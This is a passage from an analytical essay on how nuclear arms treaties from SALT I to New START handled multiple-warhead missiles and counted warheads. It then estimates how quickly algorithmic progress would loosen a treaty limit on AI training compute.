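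Kieninger believes Kissinger designed the American proposal to satisfy Congress, but also so that Moscow would reject it. He quotes no document in which Kissinger says so, but the proposal fits Nixon's instruction to hold the line, and officials had long known that the Soviet Union would refuse on-site inspection.

The advisory committee under John McCloy, a veteran of earlier disarmament negotiations, thought a compromise was still possible. It wrote to Nixon on 1 December 1970, in a letter filed with the reply from Kissinger (1970). The committee pointed out that the United States had never offered a ban on flight tests without on-site inspection, and that the Soviet Union had never refused such a ban if it came with a ban on production. The committee had also concluded that on-site inspection would add very little to American confidence in a MIRV ban.

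The committee recommended an interim standstill in which the Soviet Union would stop flight tests and the United States would restrain its deployment for a fixed period while the two governments explored a permanent ban. If Soviet tests resumed, the United States would almost certainly detect them and could resume putting MIRVs on its missiles. The committee warned that an agreement that allowed the number of warheads to increase many times over "could be widely criticized as cynical and deceptive". Kissinger replied on Christmas Eve that the Soviet delegation had been "extremely coy" when American negotiators probed it, and that he doubted its interest was serious.

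The committee was writing in a hurry because recent SS-9 tests suggested that a Soviet MIRV programme had begun. It thought the new warhead might be ready to deploy within a year and accurate enough to threaten silos by the end of 1972. This was too pessimistic, since Kieninger dates the start of Soviet MIRV testing to the summer of 1973. A test ban in 1970 could therefore still have stopped the Soviet programme, but it was too late to stop the American one. The United States finished its tests that summer, and the tables by Norris and colleagues show that the first Minuteman IIIs entered service the same year. (Kieninger gives 1971 or 1972 for the first deployment, which is hard to reconcile with more than 3,000 American missile warheads at the end of 1971.) From then on, a ban on testing alone would have left only the United States with MIRVs, which Moscow would not accept.

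### Why the United States kept its MIRVs

Kieninger explains the omission as a deliberate bet by Nixon and Kissinger on American technology. The United States could not afford to match the Soviet Union in launchers while fighting a war in Vietnam, and they hoped that MIRVs would restore its nuclear superiority. Nixon told the Joint Chiefs in August 1971, "We are not gonna freeze ourselves." When Kissinger briefed senators on the finished agreement in June 1972, he said he expected the American lead in warheads to last for the period of the agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. He said the United States had a significant advantage because the agreement had confined competition to technology.

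*The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) summarises a May 1969 memorandum to Nixon in which Kissinger objected that a MIRV ban would leave the United States with fewer warheads to retaliate with after a Soviet first strike. He also worried that a president might be less resolute in a crisis if the Soviet Union could retaliate more heavily.

Kieninger concludes that the two men misjudged the speed of the Soviet programme, but Kissinger's forecast was about right for the five years of the agreement, since most of the growth in Soviet ICBM warheads came after 1977. ACDA had already predicted in 1969 that the Soviet Union could have SS-9s with up to eight warheads each by 1978. The larger mistake was to rely on a temporary lead instead of a limit, with no plan for the years after the lead ended.

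Kissinger was looking for such a limit within a year of signing. In 1973 he told the new head of the delegation that unrestricted Soviet MIRVs would create "an unbelievable strategic problem". That May he proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on its land-based missiles, while the United States kept those it had already deployed. Brezhnev rejected this outright, and Kissinger admitted privately that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". Earlier that spring, one option had been for the United States to stop at 350 Minuteman missiles with MIRVs instead of the planned 550. *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* describes this option as one-sided, and in it Kissinger warned that the Soviet Union might respond by asking the United States to dismantle the MIRVs it already had.

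One argument for the omission is that a ban would have been hard to verify. At the July 1969 meeting, a CIA official said everyone agreed that the United States could not verify a ban on deployment by its own means, according to the Office of the Historian. A test ban also raised harder questions than its supporters sometimes admitted. Wheeler suggested that the Soviet Union could test MIRVs on shorter-range missiles. A staff memorandum, the National Reconnaissance Office's *Meeting of the Verification Group Principals* (1969), records that a senior official was displeased that a panel on MIRVs had failed to define a suitable ban on releasing several objects in space and manoeuvring there. Any definition would have had to distinguish MIRVs from the similar technique for launching several satellites on one rocket.

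The relevant standard for verification was whether the United States would notice cheating in time to respond. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told Nixon that clouds continuously covered more than half of the areas his agency searched, but he thought it could probably give timely warning of any cheating large enough to alter the strategic balance, according to the Office of the Historian. The State Department, ACDA, McCloy's committee and Kissinger's own scientific advisers all believed that American intelligence could monitor a MIRV ban without on-site inspection.

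McCloy's recollections at the July meeting also cast doubt on how much the American government wanted inspection. In earlier negotiations, he said, Washington had pressed for it harder the more Moscow resisted. When officials then studied what they would allow on American soil, they found that they were reluctant too, especially the Atomic Energy Commission and members of Congress. "Fortunately, we never had to resolve this issue," he said. The difficulty of verification explains why the United States could not accept the Soviet proposal at Vienna, but not why Nixon never offered a test ban that satellites and radars could check, while every successful American test made the problem harder.

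Other explanations rest on the interests of the armed services and weapons laboratories. York believed that engineering momentum had made MIRVs unstoppable, and the political scientist Ted Greenwood emphasised that the programme served several organisations, each for its own reasons. The Joint Chiefs clearly pushed for MIRVs. They pressed for faster development under Johnson, insisted in 1967 on inspections to verify a test ban, and told Laird in 1969 that a moratorium required trust in "an unpredictable adversary". Johnson and Rusk concealed their own views to avoid a fight with them. But under Nixon the Chiefs were pushing for what the president already wanted. He overruled ACDA and the State Department without much difficulty, and nothing in the record suggests that he would have chosen a ban if the Chiefs had been neutral.

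Soviet unwillingness is the hardest explanation to assess, because nobody put an acceptable offer to Moscow while a test ban could still have stopped both programmes. The Soviet Union had rejected a freeze in 1964, when it was far behind, and it might well have rejected another that left the United States with a partly tested MIRV. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs also noted in October 1969 that the Soviet government had been slow to accept the American invitation to talks. However, the Soviet delegation proposed a production and deployment ban in Vienna and renewed the proposal in Helsinki that November. Kieninger, who relies on American sources, accepts that Smith's plan might have failed in Moscow, but Nixon prevented Smith from finding out.

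### The case for SALT I

The agreement stopped the growth in Soviet ICBM launchers, which had been increasing by about 200 a year. Another five years at that rate would have added 1,000 launchers. If each had later received a missile with six warheads, like the SS-19, the Soviet Union could have had 6,000 more warheads. This is an upper estimate, because Podvig found that Soviet planners already intended to level off, so they might have stopped building silos sooner. Even so, the ceiling on launchers limited how many missiles the Soviet Union could convert to MIRVs.

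The United States gave up little in return. Kissinger defended the ceilings in a 1983 essay in Time, *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He wrote that the American totals were exactly the force levels the Pentagon had chosen long before the talks, and that the Soviet advantage in missiles was far too small for a surprise attack with single warheads. This argument was difficult to make in public. In May 1972 Marshall Wright, an official who dealt with Congress, predicted that most Americans would ask why, if their country needed a missile-building programme, it didn't have one.

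SALT I also produced the ABM Treaty, which its defenders consider the more important achievement. Their reasoning, as Burr explains it, is that if both countries had built nationwide missile defences, each would have wanted more missiles and more MIRVs to get through them, and then more interceptors to stop the other's missiles. Kissinger told members of Congress in 1972 that the treaty reduced the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons. In 1974 the two governments cut the permitted defence sites from two each to one, and Congress soon closed the American site.

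In the *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), Kissinger's staff expected critics of the treaty to object that the United States had accepted nearly useless defences while doing nothing about the offensive threats of the years ahead. Without the treaty, the number of warheads might have risen further. But the treaty also removed the public justification for MIRVs, and the administration could have used that opportunity to limit them.

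### Kissinger's later view

In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully in 1969 and 1970", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009). In the 1983 essay for Time he wrote that Johnson had started the programme and the Nixon administration had made it irrevocable. By his account, the administration was reluctant to give up the only funded offensive programme with which it could answer the Soviet missile build-up, and it doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American ones in the foreseeable future. He added that the Soviet Union had ignored American hints about a MIRV ban.

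The point about funding is convincing and matches what Kissinger told the Senate in 1972. His doubts about Soviet accuracy proved better founded than the alarm of the late 1970s, but they fit poorly with the administration's public use of the SS-9 threat in 1969 to justify a missile defence system. The complaint about ignored hints is the weakest, because Nixon had kept his delegation from raising MIRVs at Helsinki and the Soviet Union made a formal proposal of its own five months later.

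Kissinger had hoped that a rough balance in missiles would make a surprise attack pointless. By 1983 he thought multiple warheads had restored the attacker's advantage, even where both sides had equal numbers of missiles and warheads. He concluded that "the age of MIRVs" had "doomed the SALT approach" and that a freeze at existing levels would only preserve the danger.

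## How later nuclear treaties came to count warheads

Negotiations on a successor to SALT I began in November 1972, six months after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. The United States had already put MIRVs on hundreds of missiles, and the Soviet Union was about to test its own. A new treaty could still limit the number of missiles with MIRVs, but only if each side could tell which of the other's missiles had them.

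Agreeing on a limit for MIRVed systems proved easier than agreeing on how to verify it. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev settled on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could be MIRVed, according to a history of the talks published by the Federation of American Scientists. A year later, the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), an American working paper, still listed MIRV verification as unresolved.

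### SALT II: counting by type

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Under its counting rules, neither side needed to know what a particular silo held (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1979). If a country had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, and so did every launcher of a type developed and tested for such missiles. The Soviet SS-18 and SS-19 both had versions with one large warhead, but their silos counted as MIRVed whichever version they contained.

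The rule judged a missile by how its type had performed in tests, which both countries could observe, rather than by its load in the silo, which nobody could observe from outside. It deliberately erred on the high side. A single-warhead missile counted as one only if the country had never tested that type with MIRVs.

At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, MIRVed and single-warhead missiles stood near each other in silos that looked much alike, so the parties agreed to count every ICBM launcher in both areas as MIRVed. If either country built or converted launchers later, the treaty required those for MIRVed missiles to look different on the outside from those for other missiles.

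The ceilings were nested. Each country could have up to 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Of those, up to 1,320 could be launchers for MIRVed missiles or bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles. Within that limit, up to 1,200 could be MIRVed missile launchers, of which up to 820 could be for ICBMs. A country with 1,200 MIRVed missiles could therefore have 120 cruise-missile bombers, and had to give up one MIRVed missile for each additional one.

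SALT II also capped the number of warheads on each missile. An existing type of ICBM could carry no more than the most warheads its owner had tested on it by 1 May 1979, which was ten for the SS-18 and six for the SS-19. The United States had tested its Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with three, and promised not to exceed that number. No submarine-launched missile could carry more than 14, the number tested on Poseidon.

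In 1969 witnesses warned Congress that a country could conceal a MIRV test by releasing only one warhead. SALT II dealt with this by counting the manoeuvres a missile made to aim and release warheads, whether or not it released any. It also set minimum weights for warheads, so that a country could not fit more on a missile by making them smaller.

SALT II also removed two ambiguities in SALT I. The earlier agreement had limited increases in silo dimensions to 10 to 15 per cent without specifying whether a country could enlarge both depth and diameter. SALT II limited the increase in volume to 32 per cent, the amount gained by widening a silo by 15 per cent without deepening it (1.15² ≈ 1.32). It also defined a heavy ICBM, a term SALT I had left ambiguous, as one that weighed more, or could lift more, than the heaviest light ICBM in service when the treaty was signed.

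These limits did not require either country to remove a MIRV. The two governments agreed on a list of their forces as of 1 November 1978, which the Federation of American Scientists also reproduces. The list shows 1,046 MIRVed missile launchers for the United States and 704 for the Soviet Union, both below the ceiling of 1,200. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap 254 launchers or bombers to meet the overall limit of 2,250, but could have fitted MIRVs to 496 more missiles.

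Neither country ratified SALT II, though both observed its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. The number of Soviet ICBM warheads kept rising during those years. The treaty's caps limited the increase but allowed most of it.

### START I: a fixed number of warheads for each missile

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of July 1991 (START I) was the first to limit warheads themselves. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, each country could have up to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, with no more than 4,900 of those warheads on ballistic missiles.

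The treaty counted *attributed* warheads. A memorandum attached to it assigned a number to each existing type of missile, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that number, even if it carried fewer. The separate ceilings for heavy ICBMs were 154 missiles and 1,540 warheads, or ten attributed warheads per missile. By fixing the number of warheads attributed to each missile, negotiators could limit the total by counting missiles.

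For a new type of missile, the number of warheads counted was the most its owner had released, or simulated releasing, in a single test. A country could have kept that number low by testing a powerful missile with only a few warheads, so the treaty set a minimum based on the missile's throw weight, the weight it could lift. For most new types, the minimum was 40 per cent of the throw weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested, rounded down. A missile with a throw weight of 3,000 kilograms, whose lightest tested warhead weighed 170 kilograms, would count as carrying at least seven.

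Attribution works only if no missile carries more warheads than the treaty attributes to it. START I went furthest beyond SALT II in letting inspectors visit missile bases and check that a deployed missile was within this limit. In 1969 a House subcommittee had thought the Soviet Union almost certain to refuse such inspections.

The countries also exchanged data on the numbers, types and locations of their weapons and notified each other of changes. Missiles transmit measurements by radio during test flights, and START I prohibited both sides from encrypting or jamming these transmissions, except in a small number of tests each year. Each side also had to give the other recordings of the transmissions afterwards, whereas SALT II had left each country to observe the other's tests with its own sensors.

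A country could ask for a lower number if it permanently removed warheads from a type of missile, a practice known as *downloading*. The rules were strict because a country that removes warheads can usually put them back. For types other than Minuteman III, the reduction could not exceed four warheads per missile or 500 in total. A country that removed more than two warheads from a missile had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one. Heavy ICBMs could not be downloaded at all.

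The Soviet Union dissolved five months after START I was signed, leaving strategic weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and the treaty did not enter into force until 1994. The parties completed its reductions in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### START II and the ban on MIRVed ICBMs

START II, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed on 3 January 1993, would have removed MIRVs from land-based missiles, where they created the strongest incentive to strike first. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty II (1993)* gives the treaty's final limits as 3,500 warheads for each country, with none on MIRVed ICBMs and up to 1,750 on submarines, whose missiles could still carry several each.

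Counting would also have become simpler, because any ICBM found with more than one warhead would have been a violation. An exception in Interkomitet's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* would have let the two countries keep some of their existing missiles by removing all but one warhead from each.

The US Senate approved START II in January 1996. The Russian parliament delayed its approval for four more years, ostensibly in protest at NATO expansion and American actions in Kosovo and Iraq, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. NTI records that it approved the treaty in April 2000 on the condition that the Senate ratify a set of missile defence agreements and a 1997 protocol extending the treaty's deadlines. The Senate never ratified them. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia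 announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, according to the Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol At a Glance* (2003).

By then the two presidents had signed a much looser agreement, the Moscow Treaty of May 2002, which limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 strategic warheads but contained no rules for counting them. The Congressional Research Service (2008), which advises the US Congress, explains that the United States wanted to be free to return warheads to its missiles if conditions changed. The treaty also dropped the ban on MIRVed ICBMs, so Russia could extend the life of its SS-18s. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that a spokesman said President George W. Bush was "not terribly concerned" about how Russia deployed its warheads.

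### New START: counting the warheads themselves

START I expired in December 2009, and its inspections ended. The United States and Russia signed its replacement, New START, in April 2010. *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (NTI) allows each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers including those not deployed, and 1,550 warheads. Each missile is counted as having the number of warheads actually on it.

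This demanded more of inspectors than START I had. They no longer had to confirm only that a missile carried at most its attributed number, but that it carried exactly what its owner had declared. They did so by sampling. If a country misdeclared one missile in ten and inspectors checked ten missiles at random each year, the chance of finding at least one false declaration would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

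in the first year and about 0.88 after two. The encyclopedia article *New START* gives a total of 18 inspections a year, some of them at sites without deployed missiles.

The change in counting makes comparisons between the treaties misleading. The Council of American Ambassadors' *Key Facts About the New START Treaty* repeats the official claim that the new ceiling was 74 per cent below START I's. This compares New START's 1,550 warheads, mostly counted on missiles, with the 6,000 that a table attributed to missiles under START I. In the New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement*, a critic instead compared the new ceiling with the lower end of the Moscow Treaty's range, which gives a cut of less than 9 per cent, and doubted that New START would necessarily require any reduction in deployed warheads.

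### The same 100 missiles under each treaty

Suppose a country has 100 ICBMs in silos. Each missile now carries four warheads, but it can carry ten, and the country has tested the type with ten. The force therefore carries 400 warheads but could carry 1,000. The table shows how the treaties would count this force, and how the count would change if the country filled every missile.

| Rules | Unit | Count with four warheads on each missile | Count with ten on each |
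|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Launchers | 100 | 100 |
| SALT II | Launchers of MIRVed missiles | 100 | 100 |
| START I | Attributed warheads | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| START I, after downloading by four | Attributed warheads | 600 | Prohibited |
| New START | Warheads on the missiles | 400 | 1,000 |

Under SALT I, this force counts the same as 100 missiles with one warhead each. SALT II puts launchers of multiple-warhead missiles under a lower ceiling but does not count the warheads on them. Under START I, the force counts as 1,000 warheads, on the assumption that every missile carries a full load. Formal downloading can reduce that count to as low as 600, provided the missiles are not heavy ICBMs.

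New START gives the correct figure for the current force, which rewards a country for carrying fewer warheads. It also lets the country keep empty places for 600 more. Warheads added there would count towards the treaty's ceiling while it lasts, but the country could fill the places freely once the treaty ends. START I's count is less accurate for the current force but protects better against the country filling those places later. Switching from the START I count to the New START count would lower the country's total by 60 per cent without removing any warheads.

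### Bombers, cruise missiles and accuracy

The treaties treated bombers more leniently throughout. In the data for November 1978, neither country had any bombers equipped with long-range cruise missiles. SALT II allowed each bomber of an existing type to carry up to 20 of these missiles, and counted it as one unit under the ceiling of 1,320. START I counted ten warheads for each of the first 150 American cruise-missile bombers, although each could still carry 20. Those 150 bombers could deliver 3,000 cruise missiles but count as only 1,500 warheads. For the Soviet Union, 180 bombers with 16 cruise missiles each could deliver 2,880 and count as 1,440.

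New START counted each bomber as one warhead because neither country normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so counting the weapons on board would have given a total of almost zero. Bombers also take hours to reach their targets, which makes them poorly suited to a surprise attack. But this rule meant that the real number of deployed warheads could exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550 by a few hundred.

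None of the treaties limited accuracy, although START I capped the total throw weight of each country's missiles at 3,600 tonnes. The chance of destroying a silo depends on the square of the circular error probable (CEP). Reducing the CEP from 400 metres to 220, as Soviet engineers did between the late 1970s and 1988, therefore has the same effect as multiplying the number of warheads by (400/220)², or about 3.3, provided the warheads' errors are independent. Even a perfect count of warheads would not have measured this improvement. Accuracy is also harder to observe than the number of warheads released in a test, and American intelligence badly misjudged it even with full use of its own sensors.

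### Two decades late

The United States deployed its first MIRVs in 1970. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited MIRVed launchers. The first ceiling on warheads came with START I, which was signed in 1991 and took full effect in 2001. By then warhead numbers were falling steeply. American missiles carried about 7,800 warheads in 1986. START I allowed at most 4,900, and New START allowed 1,550 on missiles and bombers combined.

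It is hard to tell how much of that the treaties caused. The end of the Cold War gave both countries reasons to shrink their forces, and Russia could not afford to maintain the Soviet arsenal. The Moscow Treaty set a ceiling far below START I's but included no method of counting warheads. But Soviet leaders accepted START I before their state collapsed, and it required them to halve their force of 308 heavy ICBMs, the missiles that had most alarmed Washington.

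On-site inspection would have worked with the technology of 1969, but it had to wait until Mikhail Gorbachev's government agreed to let inspectors in, first under the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles and then under START I. SALT II is the more encouraging precedent for negotiators who cannot get inspections, because its type rule and warhead caps relied on tests that each country could watch from outside. Those limits came too late to prevent MIRVs and allowed too many warheads to reverse their deployment, but the same approach would have been available in 1970.

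### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, objecting to American inspections while the United States was supporting Ukraine. It also halted the data exchanges, though both governments said they would stay within the treaty's limits. The treaty could be extended only once, by up to five years. The parties extended it in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump did not take up the offer and said he wanted a new treaty that included China.

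Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, gave two main objections to New START, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The treaty did not cover Russia's shorter-range tactical nuclear weapons, and it left China free to build up its arsenal. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's representative in Geneva, told Russian state media that the treaty was not extended because Washington wanted to use its spare nuclear capability, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026).

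Both countries have that capability, whatever the American motive. According to estimates cited by Fox News, each has roughly 4,000 warheads, with about 1,700 deployed on strategic missiles and bombers. Some of the rest would fit into empty places on existing missiles. Neither country now has inspectors who could see whether the other was filling those places, as was also the case in 1972.

The Kremlin said American and Russian negotiators agreed in Abu Dhabi in February on the need to start talks quickly, but talks have not followed. In October the Kremlin's spokesman was still calling for urgent negotiations and described the situation as extremely dangerous, according to *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026) in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô.

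Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China, which has more than 600 warheads, says the United States and Russia must first cut their own arsenals substantially, as Kang reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda* (2026).

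## How algorithmic progress weakens a limit on training compute

The later nuclear treaties dealt with multiple warheads by counting them. Parties to a compute threshold can count only the operations used in training, not the efficiency of the algorithms, and researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations.

Suppose methods improve by a factor *g* each year, so that a developer needs 1/*g* as much compute as a year earlier to train an equally capable model. With *g* = 3, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when an agreement is signed takes 3 × 10²⁴ a year later and 10²⁴ after two years. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would rule this model out at first and permit it two years on. In general,

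permitted effective compute after t years = threshold × g^t

where effective compute is in terms of the methods known at signature. The time until the threshold has loosened tenfold is

months to a tenfold loss = 12 × ln 10 / ln g

The time to a tenfold loss is about 25 months at *g* = 3, 15 months at *g* = 6 and 7 months at *g* = 60. Because this time depends on the logarithm of *g*, disagreements about *g* matter less than they seem to. The highest of these rates is 20 times the lowest, but the times differ by less than a factor of four.

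### Estimates of the yearly rate

The usual historical figure is *g* ≈ 3, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024). Ho and his co-authors fitted a statistical model, in which efficiency grows exponentially with time, to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They covered only pre-training, the main phase of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives the total gain from this work as 22,000-fold. Over eleven years, that is closer to 2.5-fold a year than to 3.

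The margin of error is wide. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey that Ho wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI in February 2026, reports that a recalculation with newer data gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 64. Ho concedes that his method wrongly assumes all laboratories are equally efficient at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. If that refers to the exponent, *g* would be 3^(1/9), or about 1.13, and a threshold would take some 19 years to loosen tenfold. But Whitfill's own estimate, made with two colleagues, is also 3 a year, with an interval of 2 to 40.

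More recent models suggest a higher rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from the problem that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, soon become too easy to distinguish between new models. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale by assuming that

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α determines how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because many models were scored on several benchmarks, the researchers could compare models that had no benchmark in common.

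To get from capability to efficiency, they assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where *F* is training compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor

g = e^(Δb/k)

The paper's main estimate was about 6 a year, with confidence intervals running from 2 to 50 across different families of models. Two other calculations gave central estimates of 10 and 20. This spread is unsurprising because the formula makes *g* sensitive to *k*. If *k* were a quarter smaller and Δb unchanged, *g* would rise from 6 to about 11.

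The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose researchers want governments to halt the development of AI that would far surpass humans. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) examines how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after a model first reaches it. Scher used Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute of models released between 2023 and 2025, along with the models' scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several levels on the index, he selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and drew a line through them.

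The slopes of these lines ranged from about 2× to about 30,000× a year, with a median of 16× and a weighted average of about 60× that favoured levels with more data. Taking other evidence into account, Scher guessed 20×, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×. As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese Qwen series released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the compute, which implies a rate of roughly 40× a year.

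One reader objected that the result depended on two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The reader withdrew the objection but still thought the method exaggerated progress, because newer models are better prepared for benchmarks and use more inference. But his own forecast for one level of capability implied a 13-fold fall in the following year.

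In the February 2026 survey, Epoch AI reports a best guess that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. This is Ho's personal judgement, and it tries to include post-training, for which few developers publish their compute. The survey also makes a simpler comparison between GPT-3, from 2020, and the open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, which used about as much training compute but did much better on a well-known test of general knowledge. The difference corresponds to a factor of between 2 and 5 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three other figures, all between about 3 and 4, including a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

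This evidence supports an estimate of algorithmic progress little more precise than "several times a year." The estimates near 3 mostly reflect pre-training or older models, so a negotiator who planned around 3 would probably be using a figure from the low end of the range.

### Why the estimates measure different things

Scher distinguishes progress at the frontier from catching up, in which followers reach a capability that another model already has. Frontier progress is how much better the best model could become with the same compute. It is hard to measure because it requires knowing what older methods would have achieved at a scale nobody tried. Catching up is easier to measure and may well be faster, because followers know that the capability is possible and can often train on the output of the model that reached it first (*distillation*). Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT,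 which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's performance with 3 per cent of that model's training compute.

The relevant rate therefore depends on the threshold's purpose. If the parties want to stop anyone from reaching a capability that no model yet has, they need the frontier rate. If a dangerous model already exists and they want to keep others from reproducing it, they need the catch-up rate, and their threshold will weaken sooner. A ban on larger models would eventually slow catching up, because developers would have no new leading models to learn from, but they could keep learning from models trained before the ban for some time.

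The measured rate also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models, and removed improvements one at a time to see how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations from the literature accounted for less than another tenfold.

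They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a more demanding one. The group estimated it at 77-fold for the amounts of compute in use in 2017. The transformer and a later change in the balance between model size and training text account for 88 per cent, measured in logarithms, of the gain the group could explain at 2023 levels of compute.

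If this is right, some of what looked like steady invention came from applying a few good methods with ever more compute. A ceiling on compute would cut off that benefit, so *g* would be lower under an agreement than before. Epoch AI derives a rate of 2.23 a year at 10²³ FLOP from these experiments. At that rate, a threshold would take nearly three years to loosen tenfold. However, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. It also largely leaves out gains from better data and post-training.

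Better data may account for most algorithmic progress. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, do not differ enough in design to explain the millionfold gain that tenfold progress a year would imply. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the gain comes from training data. Developers used to train on raw text from the web. They now filter it, pay people to label examples and generate text aimed at the tasks they care about. Millidge notes that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion. He suspects that the older Llama 2 would still beat the newer Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

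A developer at a compute threshold can keep improving its data without using more compute in the final training run. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the year before its survey without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by greater scale.

A ceiling would still slow AI development considerably, even if nobody restricted research. According to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the compute behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. With *g* = 3, effective compute would have grown about 12-fold a year, and a fixed ceiling would reduce this to 3-fold for developers already at the limit. Capability in the formula above rises with the logarithm of compute, so the fraction of its growth that would remain is

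ln 3 / ln 12.3 ≈ 0.44

or about 0.56 at *g* = 6. Roughly half the growth in capability would stop, and the other half would continue with every developer in compliance.

These calculations all assume that *g* stays constant. If AI systems took over most AI research, they might find better methods much faster. Ho doubts this would cause an explosive acceleration, because many innovations help only with more training compute, but he puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year at about 15 per cent.

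### Treaty timetables

Arms control has usually taken years. The SALT I talks lasted about 30 months, from November 1969 to May 1972, and START I took about 40 months from signature to entry into force. The table shows the formulas' results for periods of those lengths.

| Yearly rate *g* | Months to a tenfold loss | Loosening in 30 months (SALT I talks) | Loosening in 40 months (START I, signature to force) |
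|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 6-fold | 10-fold |
| 3 | 25 | 16-fold | 39-fold |
| 6 | 15 | 88-fold | 390-fold |
| 10 | 12 | 320-fold | 2,200-fold |
| 60 | 7 | 28,000-fold | 850,000-fold |

If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year (*g* = 6) and a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP followed START I's timetable, then on the day the ban took effect it would permit models that would have needed about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train when it was signed.

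The bottom row is hard to believe. It would mean that after 40 months a developer could match a model that had taken 10²⁴ FLOP with little more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform in about 20 minutes. Scher measured his rate over about two years, on capabilities that other developers had already reached, and nothing suggests that it could continue for 40 months. Even the row for *g* = 10 assumes that a very fast rate persists for several years.

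During talks, negotiators can lower the proposed limit as methods improve, but only if they keep reopening a figure that both governments have started to plan around. After signature, the limit is fixed while legislatures debate it. START I took 40 months from signature to entry into force, which was unusually long because the Soviet Union broke up in the meantime. The SALT I Interim Agreement took little more than four months. Over that time, a compute threshold would loosen by a factor of about 1.5 at *g* = 3 and 1.9 at *g* = 6.

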